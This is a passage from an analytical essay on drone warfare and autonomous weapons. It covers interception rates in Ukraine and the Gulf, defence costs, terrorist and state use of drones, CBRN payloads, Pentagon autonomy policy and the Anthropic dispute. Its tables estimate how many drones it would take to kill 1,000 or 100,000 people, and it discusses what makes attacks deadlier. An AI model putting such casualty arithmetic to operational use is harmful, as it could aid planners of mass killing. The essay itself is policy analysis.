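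By late November the defenders were catching up. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) counts 255 jet drones not shot down that week, a rate of about 1,100 a month. In early December Drapatyi put the interception rate for jet drones at 80 per cent or more.

Nearly all these numbers come from Ukraine, which wants to reassure its people but also to persuade its allies to send more missiles. Drapatyi said Ukraine stops 95 to 100 per cent of ordinary Shaheds, depending on the weather, while the General Staff's figures are closer to 90. Unmanned Airspace's *Ukraine’s “counter-UAS interception rate fell from 84% in November to 81%* quotes a monitor by Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation, which found that the interception rate for long-range drones fell from 98 per cent in February 2025 to as low as 80 per cent that October. This fits the official figures but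 only weakly confirms them, because outside analysts depend heavily on the Ukrainian air force's daily reports.

Civilian deaths are a more independent check. The United Nations found that 95 per cent more civilians died in October 2026 than in October 2025. This is consistent with more drones getting through, but missiles also contributed. Ballistic missiles are much harder to stop than even jet-powered drones. Ukraine stopped only 8 per cent of Russia's from September to November, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026).

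### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran in late February 2026, and Iran retaliated against American bases and the Arab states of the Gulf. On 1 March it launched 867 drones and 339 missiles at them, according to CSIS's *Unpacking Iran’s Drone Campaign in the Gulf*. The daily total fell to between 190 and 392 for the rest of the week.

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), which faced the most drones, reported stopping 94 per cent of them in the first three days (Dent, Eisenstadt and colleagues, *War Comes to the Gulf*, 2026). CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* gives interception rates of 80 to 90 per cent for some Gulf states and warns that the United States had not independently verified the figures. It is also unclear whether the totals include drones that American forces shot down.

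Even at these rates, Iran did serious economic damage. BISI's *The Shahed model* lists a refinery in Kuwait, desalination plants in the UAE and Dubai's airport among the places hit. In the crowded sky, Kuwaiti air defences also shot down three American F-15E fighters by mistake.

Over time, the supply of missiles became the main difficulty. Fox News reported estimates from the Jewish Institute for National Security of America that Bahrain had used up to 87 per cent of its Patriot missiles, and Kuwait and the UAE about 75 per cent. An official interviewed for *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses* (Turse, 2026) said that by July American forces were deliberately letting some Iranian missiles and drones through to save interceptors, but only when they judged that no American lives were at risk. Even so, Iranian attacks killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan on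 17 and 18 July. CSIS estimated in May that rebuilding stocks of Patriot and THAAD missiles would take at least three years.

### What an interception costs

| Defence | Cost | Compared with a Shahed at $20,000–70,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | About $4 million per shot | 57 to 200 times as much |
| UAE average, by Grieco's estimate | $500,000–1.5 million per drone destroyed | 7 to 75 times as much |
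| Ukrainian interceptor drone | $2,000–5,000 each | 3 to 25 per cent as much |

The UAE estimate comes from Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. Outside the Beltway's *The Logistics of Massive Air Defense* reproduces her calculation that Iran spent $11 million to $27 million on 541 drones, and the UAE spent $253 million to $759 million shooting down 506 of them. News reports often quote this as $20 to $28 of defence for every dollar of attack. That range comes from dividing the low estimate by the low one and the high by the high. Other combinations give ratios as low as 9 or as high as 69. Hvylya, citing the Financial Times, gives a more cautious figure from Grieco of at least ten to one.

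Analysts also disagree about which weapons the Gulf states used against drones. Military Times (2026) lists Patriots among the weapons used against cheap drones, but CSIS reports that the Gulf states generally saved them for use against missiles and relied on helicopters, aircraft and short-range defences to stop drones. If CSIS is right, cost ratios based on a $4 million Patriot missile overstate the cost of stopping a drone.

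Karako thinks people pay too much attention to these ratios and should ask what the defender can afford. The value of what the defender is protecting matters too. BISI puts the revenue lost after Iran's attack on Qatar's Ras Laffan gas complex at $20 billion, enough to buy 5,000 Patriot missiles. However, defenders can only buy as many missiles as factories have made, however much money they have.

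Interceptor drones can destroy ordinary Shaheds for less than the Shaheds cost. Even if it took four flights to destroy one Shahed and every interceptor was lost, the interceptors would cost $8,000 to $20,000, no more than the lowest estimate of a Shahed's price. Interceptors are also much quicker to make than missiles, and Ukraine produced 40,000 in January 2026. They lose their cost advantage against small drones. A $2,000 interceptor costs at least four times as much as a basic FPV drone, and ten times the $200 for which Weaver thought a factory could make a slaughterbot.

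### Sustained campaigns and surprise attacks

Paul Scharre told Breaking Defense in 2019 that a growing threat would give people more reason to invest in countermeasures, and this has happened. Ukraine made interceptor drones a main part of its defences within about a year, and raised its interception rate for jets from 55 to 80 per cent in about three months. By August 2026, companies in the United States and India were competing to build interceptors for about $5,000, according to *Iran war's new defence lesson* (Stephen N R, 2026).

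But the investment tends to come late. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official under President Biden, says in Oman Observer's *How Iran’s low-tech drones have cost the US* that drones had been a priority there for years, but nobody had felt enough pressure "to scale a solution". Shaheds had been hitting Ukrainian cities since 2022. Ukraine was slow too. In *A war of drones*, Harasym and colleagues criticise its leaders for failing to foresee the jets, and manufacturers said in October that they might need up to six months to build enough new interceptors and train pilots.

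In a long campaign, defenders can learn from early losses, attack launch sites and build shelters, but these measures do not help people who do not know that an attack is coming. An article in Breaking Defense describes a scenario in which small drones from hidden containers attack American officials at their homes the day before China invades Taiwan. The article suggests that such an attack "might only work once", like the hijackings of 11 September 2001, but a single attack could still be disastrous if it were large enough.

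Russell objects to relying on defences mainly because nobody can cover every street and crowd. Ukraine's experience partly supports him. In February 2026, interceptor drones accounted for 70 per cent of the attack drones destroyed over the Kyiv region, more than twice their national share. Other weapons may destroy a larger share elsewhere, but even after years of war, Ukraine concentrates its newest defences around its capital. To fill gaps, it lets private companies defend their own sites, but these companies have destroyed far fewer drones than the armed forces.

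Surprise matters less where defences are already in place. Iran's opening salvo was its largest of the first week, but the UAE still reported stopping nearly all the drones. The Gulf states had spent years building up their air defences and had reason to expect retaliation. Ukraine's 2025 raid on Russian bomber bases is a better example of surprise, because the drones took off close to their targets.

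Weaver argued in 2017 that governments should prepare for this case in advance. He thought civilian defences would be harder to develop than military ones because police cannot fire bullets or lasers over a crowd, most towns cannot afford a million-dollar system, and equipment carried in every patrol car cannot be kept secret. He proposed many small research grants, run by the National Science Foundation and the Department of Homeland Security, so that factories could quickly produce defences when needed.

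Interceptor drones have since solved part of the cost problem, but safety is still a problem. Officials blamed a Russian drone for an explosion near Kyiv this autumn, while witnesses told the Associated Press that a Ukrainian air-defence rocket had caused it. People under attack may accept the risk from their own air defences, but a city at peace would be much less willing to keep such weapons ready.

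### How interception changes the estimate

The table shows how much these rates affect the multiplication estimate. It varies only the share of drones that defenders stop, and assumes 0.11 deaths for each drone that gets through, the highest of the October assumptions.

| Share stopped | Deaths per 100 drones | Drones for 1,000 deaths | Drones for 100,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 9,100 | 910,000 |
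| 50% | 5.5 | 18,000 | 1.8 million |
| 75% (October 2026) | 2.7 | 37,000 | 3.7 million |
| 90% | 1.1 | 91,000 | 9.1 million |
| 99% | 0.11 | 910,000 | 91 million |

Stopping half the drones halves the deaths, while raising the interception rate from 90 to 99 per cent cuts the remaining deaths by nine-tenths. Those last few percentage points are probably the hardest to gain. No country has shown that it can sustain a 99 per cent interception rate against attacks of this size.

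The table applies the same interception rate to attacks of every size, but defenders have limited crews and ammunition. If they could stop at most 1,000 drones in a night, they could stop all of a 1,000-drone attack but only a tenth of a 10,000-drone one. Ukraine had not reached its limit on 23–24 March 2026, when it claimed to have stopped 931 of 982 drones and missiles, or 95 per cent, which was better than its average for the month. Nobody has yet tested a defence against 10,000 long-range drones in one night.

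Kallenborn thinks drone swarms are a less reliable deterrent than nuclear weapons because there are various defences against them. A state that threatens to destroy a city needs to be confident that enough of its weapons will arrive, which is difficult when interception rates move by 25 percentage points in three months. A terrorist group can tolerate more uncertainty about how many will arrive.

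Even with no defences, it would take 910,000 Shaheds to kill 100,000 people at October's rate, so defences are only part of the reason such attacks fall far short of mass destruction. Weapons that hunt individuals might kill more people per drone. If each drone that got through had an even chance of killing someone, 200,000 could kill 100,000 undefended people. If defences stopped 90 per cent of the drones, the attacker would need 2 million. An even chance is probably too high, since the attacks around Kherson injured about ten people for every one they killed. At one death for every ten drones, killing 100,000 undefended people would take a million drones, about a tenth of what Ukraine makes in a year. Moving them all into position undetected could be harder than making them.

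## Who would use drones for mass killing, and with what payloads

Stuart Russell's argument depends on someone wanting to kill large numbers of people and choosing autonomous drones to do it. Plenty of people want to kill civilians. *What's driving conflict today?* (2025), by ACLED, which records political violence worldwide, reports more than 56,000 incidents of violence against civilians in 2025, the most in five years. But the perpetrators already have rifles, artillery and bombs. Autonomous drones would matter if they let these people kill more than they do now, or gave people who lack such weapons the same ability to kill.

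### Kallenborn's four roles

Kallenborn asks how well drone swarms would serve the purposes for which states and terrorists have wanted weapons of mass destruction (WMD). He judges them by the harm they can inflict, the defences available against them, their stealth, and their persistence, meaning how long they remain a threat.

| Role | Attributes that matter most | Kallenborn's verdict on swarms |
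|---|---|---|
| Strategic deterrent | All four | Less reliable than nuclear weapons |
| Mass-casualty weapon | Harm, defences, stealth | Highly effective against unprotected people |
| Assassination | Stealth, then defences | Unattractive to most states, less so to terrorists |
| Denying an area | Persistence, then harm and defences | Depends on the circumstances |

He rates swarms highly as mass-casualty weapons because they can spread out to reach people over a wide area, and because their most likely victims are infantry, who have few air defences of their own, and crowds of civilians, who have none.

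Kallenborn rates swarms lower as deterrents because an opponent with defences is less likely to believe the threat, and cites a count of 537 counter-drone systems on the market. In a later essay, he allows that swarms may be useful deterrents for states without nuclear weapons. Iran is a rough test, since it had a large stock of long-range drones, though not swarms. The United States and Israel still attacked it in February 2026. That fits Kallenborn's original doubts, but one failure proves little because nobody can count the attacks that a threat has prevented.

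A swarm is too conspicuous for assassination, and any drone that the defenders shoot down may reveal who sent it. A few drones may do better. Two drones failed to kill Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in 2018, and Kallenborn suggests that 30 might have had more success. But *On the Horizon*, a study of terrorist drones from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reports that a drone unit of the Syrian rebel group Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) killed the government's head of military security in the city of Hama in 2024.

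Kallenborn doubts that swarms can deny an area for long, because small drones soon run out of power and recharging stations would be targets. The attacks on civilians around Kherson suggest that endurance matters less than he thought, because Russian operators kept people off the streets there for months by repeatedly launching new drones.

### A state at war

A state that wants to destroy a city has better weapons than small drones, such as glide bombs and missiles, which carry far more explosive. Buildings do not move, so the attacker needs only their coordinates, and software that searches for targets adds little. That software is more useful against soldiers in the field, who move and use jammers, so armies have a strong reason to develop it for that purpose. The main danger to civilians from a state at war is therefore that it will build autonomous weapons to fight an army and later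 use them against a town.

Kallenborn argues that a state might prefer drones to traditional WMD partly because fewer laws and taboos restrict them. President Trump ordered strikes on Syria in April 2018 after chemical attacks there. A government that killed the same number of people with drones might escape such a response. But it would also escape one if it used ordinary bombs, as the Syrian government did for years, so drones have this advantage over gas but not over conventional weapons.

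Full autonomy also carries military risks. A coding error could turn the weapons on the army's own soldiers, and an enemy could try to cause such errors through a cyberattack. A swarm that strays across a border could bring another country into the war. Kallenborn adds that some services may resist full autonomy for cultural reasons. He notes that pilots dominate the US Air Force, which likes to call its drones "remotely piloted". He concludes that states might still accept these risks, especially if their enemies did so first.

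### A government or militia against a population

Drones have killed many civilians with little protection in Sudan, where the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF) have both used them in a war that began in 2023. The UN Human Rights Office confirmed at least 2,230 civilian deaths between January and October 2026, and drone strikes caused more than 1,630 of them, according to allAfrica's *2,230 Civilian Deaths in Sudan in 10 Months, Most From Drone Strikes* (2026). The strikes hit markets, hospitals and schools, often far from the front.

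That is about 163 deaths a month. In Ukraine, long-range drones and missiles together killed at least 177 civilians in October 2026, when Russia launched thousands of drones. Nobody has published how many drones both sides in Sudan use, but the number is almost certainly far smaller, so each drone must kill many more people on average. The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026) reports ACLED's finding that drones killed at least 2,670 people in Sudan in 2025, including combatants. Deaths rose by 600 per cent from the year before while attacks rose by 81 per cent, so the average attack killed nearly four times as many people.

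These figures support Kallenborn's view that drones are most dangerous to unprotected people. They also suggest that an estimate based on Ukraine, which has shelters and air defences, is too low for a country with neither. But as far as anyone has reported, people rather than autonomous systems chose the targets in Sudan. The attacks were deadly because they hit crowded, poorly defended places.

Autonomy would reduce the number of people needed to carry out a massacre. That matters less to a group that already has enough willing killers, as the RSF seems to have had. ACLED recorded more than 4,200 civilians killed in RSF attacks in the first 11 months of 2025, and describes executions, shelling of residential areas and ethnically motivated violence. Even if all 2,670 people killed by drones in Sudan that year had been civilian victims of the RSF, the group would have killed more than 1,500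 others by different means.

Autonomy would change the most for a government that cannot rely on its soldiers to fire on their own people, which is the situation that worries Scharre. There is no recorded case of such a government using autonomous weapons against its people.

Another possible attraction is selectivity. Kallenborn warns that autonomous swarms could appeal to "particularly nefarious states" as genocidal weapons, because signs of ethnicity are often visible and software may be able to detect them. How useful this would be depends on the victims. During the Rwandan genocide, militiamen at roadblocks checked identity cards because they could not reliably tell Tutsi from Hutu by looking. Image-recognition software would have had the same difficulty. Where a group lives in its own villages or districts, the killers can attack those places with ordinary bombs. Software that recognises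 people by their appearance would add most where a visibly distinct group lives among others whom the government wants to spare. It would still make many mistakes, although a government planning genocide might not care.

Drones can also make responsibility harder to establish. In October 2026, local activists and a separatist group said that a Malian army drone had killed at least 13 civilians near the Mauritanian border, while the army said that it had targeted militants (ABC News' *Mali drone strike kills 13 civilians, activists say* (2026)). With an autonomous drone, an army could also blame a software error. There would be no live video from a pilot, which can show that the person in control knew the victims were civilians. But someone would have to specify in code whom the weapon should attack. Investigators recovered code of this kind from the wreckage of Russian Molniya drones, and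 an order to kill civilians would be hard to explain away if they found it in a drone's wreckage.

A government persecuting a group would still need drones, technicians to prepare them and suppliers who keep delivering. ACLED says that the Sudanese army gets its drone technology from Turkey, Russia, Iran and Egypt, and that the RSF gets its through networks linked to the United Arab Emirates. Outsiders can put pressure on such suppliers, whereas nobody can cut off the supply of machetes. But outsiders have not stopped drones from reaching Sudan.

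### Terrorist groups

Very few terrorist groups have wanted to kill as many people as possible. Kallenborn gives two examples: Aum Shinrikyo, which hoped to start an apocalyptic civil war, and RISE, a radical environmental group that wanted to kill most of humanity with biological weapons and repopulate the earth with its own kind. Both chose disease or poison and failed to cause mass death. Most groups have more limited aims, such as frightening the public or driving out an army, which they can pursue with far smaller attacks.

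ACLED counts 469 non-state groups that used drones in attacks at least once in the five years to 2025, including insurgents, militias and drug cartels as well as terrorists. Of these, 58 did so for the first time in 2025. *On the Horizon* describes long plateaus in armed groups' use of drones, broken by sudden jumps. Groups experimented without much success from the 1990s until 2014. The Islamic State then armed commercial drones in large numbers, and other groups copied its methods for years with little change. The study predicts that the war in Ukraine will set off another jump.

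The number of attacks has since risen quickly. ADF Magazine reports nearly 60 insurgent drone attacks in Africa in 2025, almost three times as many as in 2024. For Colombia, The Guardian reports two counts for 2025, 149 and 333 attacks, each several times higher than the year before. Most of the Colombian attacks targeted police, soldiers and rival groups.

The death tolls have mostly stayed low. In July 2026, a drone attack combined with an ambush killed ten police officers in north-western Pakistan (The Jerusalem Post, *Islamist terrorist drone attack and ambush kill 10 in Pakistan, police say*). In the nearby district of Bannu, a quadcopter killed two civilians in September (Nasruminallah, 2026, *Two civilians killed in Bannu quadcopter attack, police say*). Repeated quadcopter strikes on a tribal peace gathering there injured ten people in November (Nasruminallah, 2026, *Drone attacks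 target Bannu peace jirga*).

In a much deadlier attack in October 2023, drones hit a graduation ceremony at a military academy in Homs, Syria. The Syrian health ministry counted 81 dead and 239 injured, while a monitoring group counted 116 dead, including 30 civilians, according to the German broadcaster DW. The government blamed terrorist groups without naming one. L'Orient Today's *Syria mourns scores killed in drone attack on military academy* calls the drones a swarm, though this may only mean there were several. Like the strikes in Sudan, the attack killed so many people because it hit a dense crowd in the open.

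Terrorists have killed as many people by simpler means. One man with a lorry killed 86 people in Nice in 2016, and gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 in and around Paris in 2015. Neither attack needed aircraft or a technical programme that the police might have noticed. When Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, it used drones to disable watchtowers, cameras and communications along the border, but gunmen on the ground did most of the killing.

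Drones do have one clear advantage over lorries and guns because the attackers can stay away from the scene. They do not have to be ready to die, and a group that escapes can strike again. Drones may also cause more fear than their death tolls suggest. Dass (2026), in *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism*, finds that lone attackers and small cells are increasingly trying to use commercial drones, and that the psychological effect can be large even with a small payload. Kallenborn adds that drones could have symbolic value for groups that resent Western drone strikes in Muslim countries.

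A piloted drone already offers all of this. *Moving Targets*, another study from the Combating Terrorism Center, argues that anyone can now buy the hardware and software needed for precise attacks from a distance, because they are ordinary commercial products. If that is right, a treaty on autonomous weapons would do little to prevent drone terrorism, and something other than a lack of autonomy has kept the death tolls low. Autonomy would help a group that has more drones than trained pilots, but most groups have not yet launched as many drones as they could fly by hand.

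*Swarming Terror* (Kallenborn, Ackerman and Bleek, 2022) argues that terrorist attacks with many drones could, at the extreme, cause mass casualties. Terrorists could acquire numerous drones quite easily, it argues, but would have considerable difficulty using them together. Kallenborn notes elsewhere that true swarms need a strong industrial base. A group without one would have to get its swarm from a state.

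For their own reasons, governments sometimes deliberately give advanced weapons to armed groups. According to reports from late 2024, Ukrainian intelligence had supplied HTS with about 150 first-person-view drones and 20 experienced operators to fight the Syrian government, an ally of Russia. The United States listed HTS as a terrorist organisation at the time. The Houthi movement in Yemen has drones with a range of up to 2,500 kilometres, largely thanks to Iran. However, groups like these hold territory and depend on a sponsor, so they have more to lose from retaliation than a small cell does. Their sponsors also have good reason not to supply a weapon that could kill a city's population if investigators might trace it.

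### Chemical and biological agents

A drone can also carry a payload deadlier than explosives. If the attack would kill about as many people with human pilots in control, the mass casualties are due to the payload rather than to autonomy.

Kallenborn and Philipp Bleek studied how swarms could be combined with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons in a 2018 *Nonproliferation Review* article, which they summarised in War on the Rocks' *Drones of Mass Destruction*. They argue that swarms would help attackers using chemical and biological weapons more than they would help defenders. Swarms could make these weapons more reliable and less likely to harm people the attacker did not mean to hit. Kallenborn and Bleek worry that this would weaken the practical and moral case against such weapons, and so encourage more states to acquire them.

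They illustrate the moral case with a 1968 accident in which nerve agent drifted from an army test site in Utah and killed thousands of sheep. The public outcry helped bring about the review that ended the American biological weapons programme. People might have objected less if they had thought the army could control where the agent went.

This is a reasonable worry about the spread of chemical weapons but a weaker argument about mass killing. More precise delivery would mostly help an attacker harm chosen people with less agent. Drones also don't help an attacker make the agent, the step at which Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons programme failed. Kallenborn and Bleek themselves say that laws, public opinion and political leaders may prevent a revival of these weapons even if drones make them more usable.

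Drones have already delivered chemicals in Ukraine. In July 2025 the Dutch and German intelligence services said that Russian forces were regularly using tear gas and a choking agent, sometimes dropped from drones, to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of their trenches so that they could be shot. Russia denies using chemical weapons. The Dutch government linked at least three deaths directly to the chemicals, so conventional weapons caused most of the deaths in these attacks. Human operators controlled the drones, and autonomy probably would not have changed the result.

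Swarms could also help defenders search for hidden stocks of chemical weapons or map a contaminated area. Kallenborn and Bleek consider these uses less important, partly because chemical and biological attacks are rare and partly because nobody knows whether reliable detectors can be made small enough. They recommend export controls on drones that can swarm. They also want the State Department to consider how the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among exporting countries that restricts individual drones, should treat swarming technology.

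### Nuclear and chemical plants

Kallenborn lists nuclear and chemical plants among the places where drones could do indirect harm, by releasing dangerous material that is already there. Such a release could kill thousands of people, as an accidental gas leak at a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, did in 1984. The material at the plant would in effect be the payload, and because the plant stays in one place, an attacker would not need software to find it.

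Drones have struck nuclear sites during the war in Ukraine. In April 2024 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) confirmed drone strikes on the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which Russian forces occupy. Russia and Ukraine blamed each other. In February 2025 a drone seriously damaged the shelter over the destroyed reactor at Chornobyl. Ukraine said the drone was Russian, which Russia denied. The IAEA reported that radiation levels remained normal in both cases.

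These cases offer only limited reassurance, because nobody has shown that either attack was meant to cause a release, and two incidents are weak evidence of what a determined state could do. A state with that aim would also have missiles and heavy bombs, which are better than small drones for attacking large structures. Drones would let a terrorist group attack without getting past the guards at the gate, but it would make little difference whether people or software flew them.

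### Poseidon and other nuclear-armed drones

Russia's Poseidon is an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo designed to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean to an enemy coast. President Vladimir Putin announced it in March 2018 and said in October 2025 that Russia had tested it with its reactor running. Russian reports have put its warhead's yield at anywhere from 2 to 100 megatons. A 2-megaton warhead is more plausible and would still be more than 100 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Many experts doubt Russian media claims that Poseidon could flood a coastline with a radioactive tidal wave.

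Poseidon is a weapon of mass destruction because of its warhead, and it would do the same damage if a crew steered it. If people choose the target city before launch, it is not an autonomous weapon. The lack of a crew matters more for control after launch. A ballistic missile reaches its target in about half an hour, while Poseidon might travel for days, and its owners could find it difficult to contact it underwater if they changed their minds.

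Poseidon also adds little to the number of people Russia could kill, because Russian missiles can already destroy every large coastal city in the United States. Russia says Poseidon is meant to get around American missile defences. Kallenborn and Bleek doubt that better delivery of this kind would fundamentally change nuclear competition, and point out that North Korea can deter the United States to a significant degree with a small and simple arsenal. They think drones that help find or stop an opponent's nuclear weapons would matter more.

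## How military doctrine moves toward delegated mass attack

A series of small decisions, each made for an ordinary military reason, could give an army autonomous weapons able to attack thousands of targets without a person choosing any of them. Such weapons could threaten a city's population even if the army's commanders never set out to kill it. Several of these decisions extend delegation, which means authorising a system in advance to choose and attack targets within set limits.

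| Step | Military reason | How far armies had gone by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Onboard guidance for the last stretch | Jamming cuts the radio link | Routine in Russia and Ukraine |
| Permission to attack a class of object in an area | The operator cannot see the target, or does not know where it is | Russia over Zaporizhzhia; Ukraine in trials |
| One operator launching many drones | Trained crews are scarce | Ukraine, in small groups; hundreds at once remain a proposal |
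| Buying drones by the hundred thousand | Drones are cheap, and armies lose most of them | Russia and Ukraine; the United States plans to |
| Assignment to strategic targets | Drones cost less than missiles | Russia and Ukraine, with preset or piloted drones; no known case with autonomous ones |

### From homing to permission by class and area

Jamming is the usual reason for the first step. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes the radio link as the one weakness shared by today's uncrewed systems, most of which crash or drift off course without it. Software that tracks a target during the last stretch of flight lets the drone finish its attack after the link fails. In Ukraine, automatic target recognition and help with navigation are already routine. A person still picks the target, so this step alone does not produce an autonomous weapon.

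In the second step, a commander permits attacks on any object of a given class, such as a truck or a fuel tank, inside a given area. The weapon can then work where no signal reaches and against targets whose exact position nobody knows. The idea predates current drones. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition from around 1990, circles over an area and dives on enemy radars that transmit there. The same permission is far more dangerous when the class is a common object, because many civilians drive trucks but few own anything the Harpy could mistake for an air-defence radar.

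Russia's Molniya drones over Zaporizhzhia and the reported Ukrainian test near Bakhmut apply this idea with cameras. It is less clear how widely armies have taken this step. CSIS writes that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia has come closest with a drone called the V2U. Later in the same paper, it writes that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. These statements could both be true if "end-to-end" also requires the drone to plan its own route and choose how to strike. An AFP report in Gulf News, *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026), said in November that autonomous weapons were not yet in widespread use, though analysts said that Russia had deployed them in Ukraine and the United States in its attacks on Iran. The report does not name the American weapons.

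### One operator, many drones

According to CSIS, it still takes three to six people to hit a target with a small first-person-view attack drone: a pilot, someone watching the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides on the attack. CSIS concludes that software is "the only way out" of needing so many people.

A shortage of drone crews pushes armies towards autonomy mostly when they want much larger or more sudden attacks than they make now, because one crew can fly several drones a day. Suppose Ukraine launched 300,000 drones a month and each crew flew five a day. It would need 2,000 crews, or 6,000 to 12,000 people, which a large army can find. Ten times as many drones would take 60,000 to 120,000 people, and launching thousands at the same moment would take a separate crew for each drone.

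Ukraine and Russia are both developing software that could eventually direct mass attacks. Ukraine's Delta began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in Donbas. It now combines data from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilian reports, and helps units keep their drones out of one another's way. Russia is building a similar system, Svod. CSIS expects this kind of software to direct hundreds or thousands of machines and, in time, to select targets as well. That remains a proposal, and the documented cases are much smaller. In one Ukrainian unit, for example, a single operator runs a raid by five bomber drones.

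The authors want the official definition of an autonomous weapon to cover this software as well as the drones. This is reasonable, because if a program assigns a target to each of a thousand simple homing munitions and nobody checks the list, people have delegated the choice of targets to the program, even though no munition chose its own target.

### Buying drones by the hundred thousand

Russia and Ukraine already make small drones by the million. The United States started later. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, mainly to offset China's advantage in numbers. Bajak (2023) reported in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that the programme might force earlier decisions about letting machines kill.

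The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) replaced Replicator in late 2025. According to CSIS, it began with $225 million, and the Pentagon then requested roughly $54 billion for it in the 2027 fiscal year, about 240 times as much. Congress does not have to approve the request. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched the separate Drone Dominance programme in December 2025, he promised the armed forces hundreds of thousands of small drones by 2027.

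Hegseth has also been changing who is in charge of uncrewed systems. In July 2026 he ordered the creation of a single manager for them who reports directly to the top of the department (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, whose mission is to build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" while "winning the cost exchange". *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and that the command is to begin work by 1 October 2027. A new unified command needs legislation, but the officials in charge wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

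The command's name is weak evidence that the military will delegate attacks to machines, since the Pentagon's drone programmes also buy drones that people pilot. But a large stock of piloted drones could become autonomous quite quickly if the hardware can run new software.

### Strategic targets

Militaries already use drones to attack cities and national economies. By CSIS's count, Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles at Ukraine in October 2025, or nearly 24 drones per missile. Ukraine uses drones to attack refineries deep inside Russia and has also used them against parked bombers. But in these attacks, people chose the targets in advance or flew the drones themselves.

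No army is known to have given autonomous weapons a strategic task. The attack on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia comes closest, because it took place in a large city, but one petrol station matters little to a country's economy.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Department of Defense directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, issued in 2012 and last reissued in January 2023. It does not ban these weapons, but it requires designers to let the people in charge of a weapon exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use it. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that this phrase has never been clearly defined. A commander who names a class of object and draws a box on a map could plausibly claim to have exercised such judgment.

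*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) discusses the three levels of autonomy that the directive distinguishes. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon selects targets itself, but a person can watch and stop it. A fully autonomous weapon needs no further intervention. The directive requires checks of each system's hardware and software, and senior officials decide whether to approve the more autonomous systems. When the Pentagon reissued the directive in 2023, Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told Breaking Defense that a new working group would support these officials but they would still make the decision.

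These rules apply mainly to the second step, permission by class and area. A weapon that homes in on a target a person picked is semi-autonomous. The directive provides for reviews of types of weapon, but it does not limit how many the armed forces may buy or how many one person may launch. It also excludes mines and cyber weapons.

In 2026 the administration set out to loosen these restraints. On 9 January Hegseth ordered that companies selling AI to the Pentagon must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Human Rights Watch (2026) read that month's AI memo as apparently removing the requirement for human judgment. That reading probably goes too far, because National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which President Trump signed on 5 June, told the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09 and so treated the directive as still in force. The memorandum set a deadline of 3 September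 and required a review every year. The rewrite was still pending when Tan wrote in late July. In mid-November AFP still used the phrase about human judgment to describe American policy, which is weak evidence that the principle has survived.

Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the hurry in a letter to Hegseth a week after Trump signed. He wrote that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American troops, allies and civilians, and that allied governments might respond by closing their bases or airspace to American forces (Gallego, 2026). An enemy who understood this might trick a hastily fielded weapon into making such an attack. Even a government that cares only about military power therefore has a reason to test its weapons properly.

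The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to put stricter rules into law. Its draft of the 2027 defence bill, as Liang describes it, would require that people can supervise autonomous weapons and stop them, and that the weapons keep records of how they selected targets. A strict reading would rule out drones that operate without a radio link, which jamming makes the most attractive, because nobody can supervise or recall them. The effect would depend largely on whether a preset time limit counts as a way of stopping a drone.

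The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies and recommends a command for robotics and autonomous systems. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. The administration has proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would test the weapons. Puresource News quotes Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's AI targeting programme, Project Maven, as calling speed without proper testing "a catastrophe waiting to happen".

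### The dispute with Anthropic

Private companies have also tried to set limits. Anthropic, whose Claude models the American government was using, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers through whom an enemy might sabotage American systems. According to Human Rights Watch, the Pentagon quickly signed a deal with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI. A federal judge later temporarily blocked the designation and an order barring government agencies from using Anthropic's products, according to Hoodline (2026), which cites CBS News.

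The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed partly about who should decide how the armed forces may use a product. The Pentagon held that the law sets the limits and that a supplier should not add its own. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was largely technical, so it could lapse as the models improve. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that "today, frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough" to power such weapons.

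A company's refusal probably does little to slow the first two steps. Russia's Molniya drones, for example, operate without a frontier model. Such models would be more useful for planning large attacks and assigning targets, and a supplier's refusal could significantly delay that work if no rival took the contract. CSIS wants the military to own this planning software partly to protect it from decisions by chief executives.

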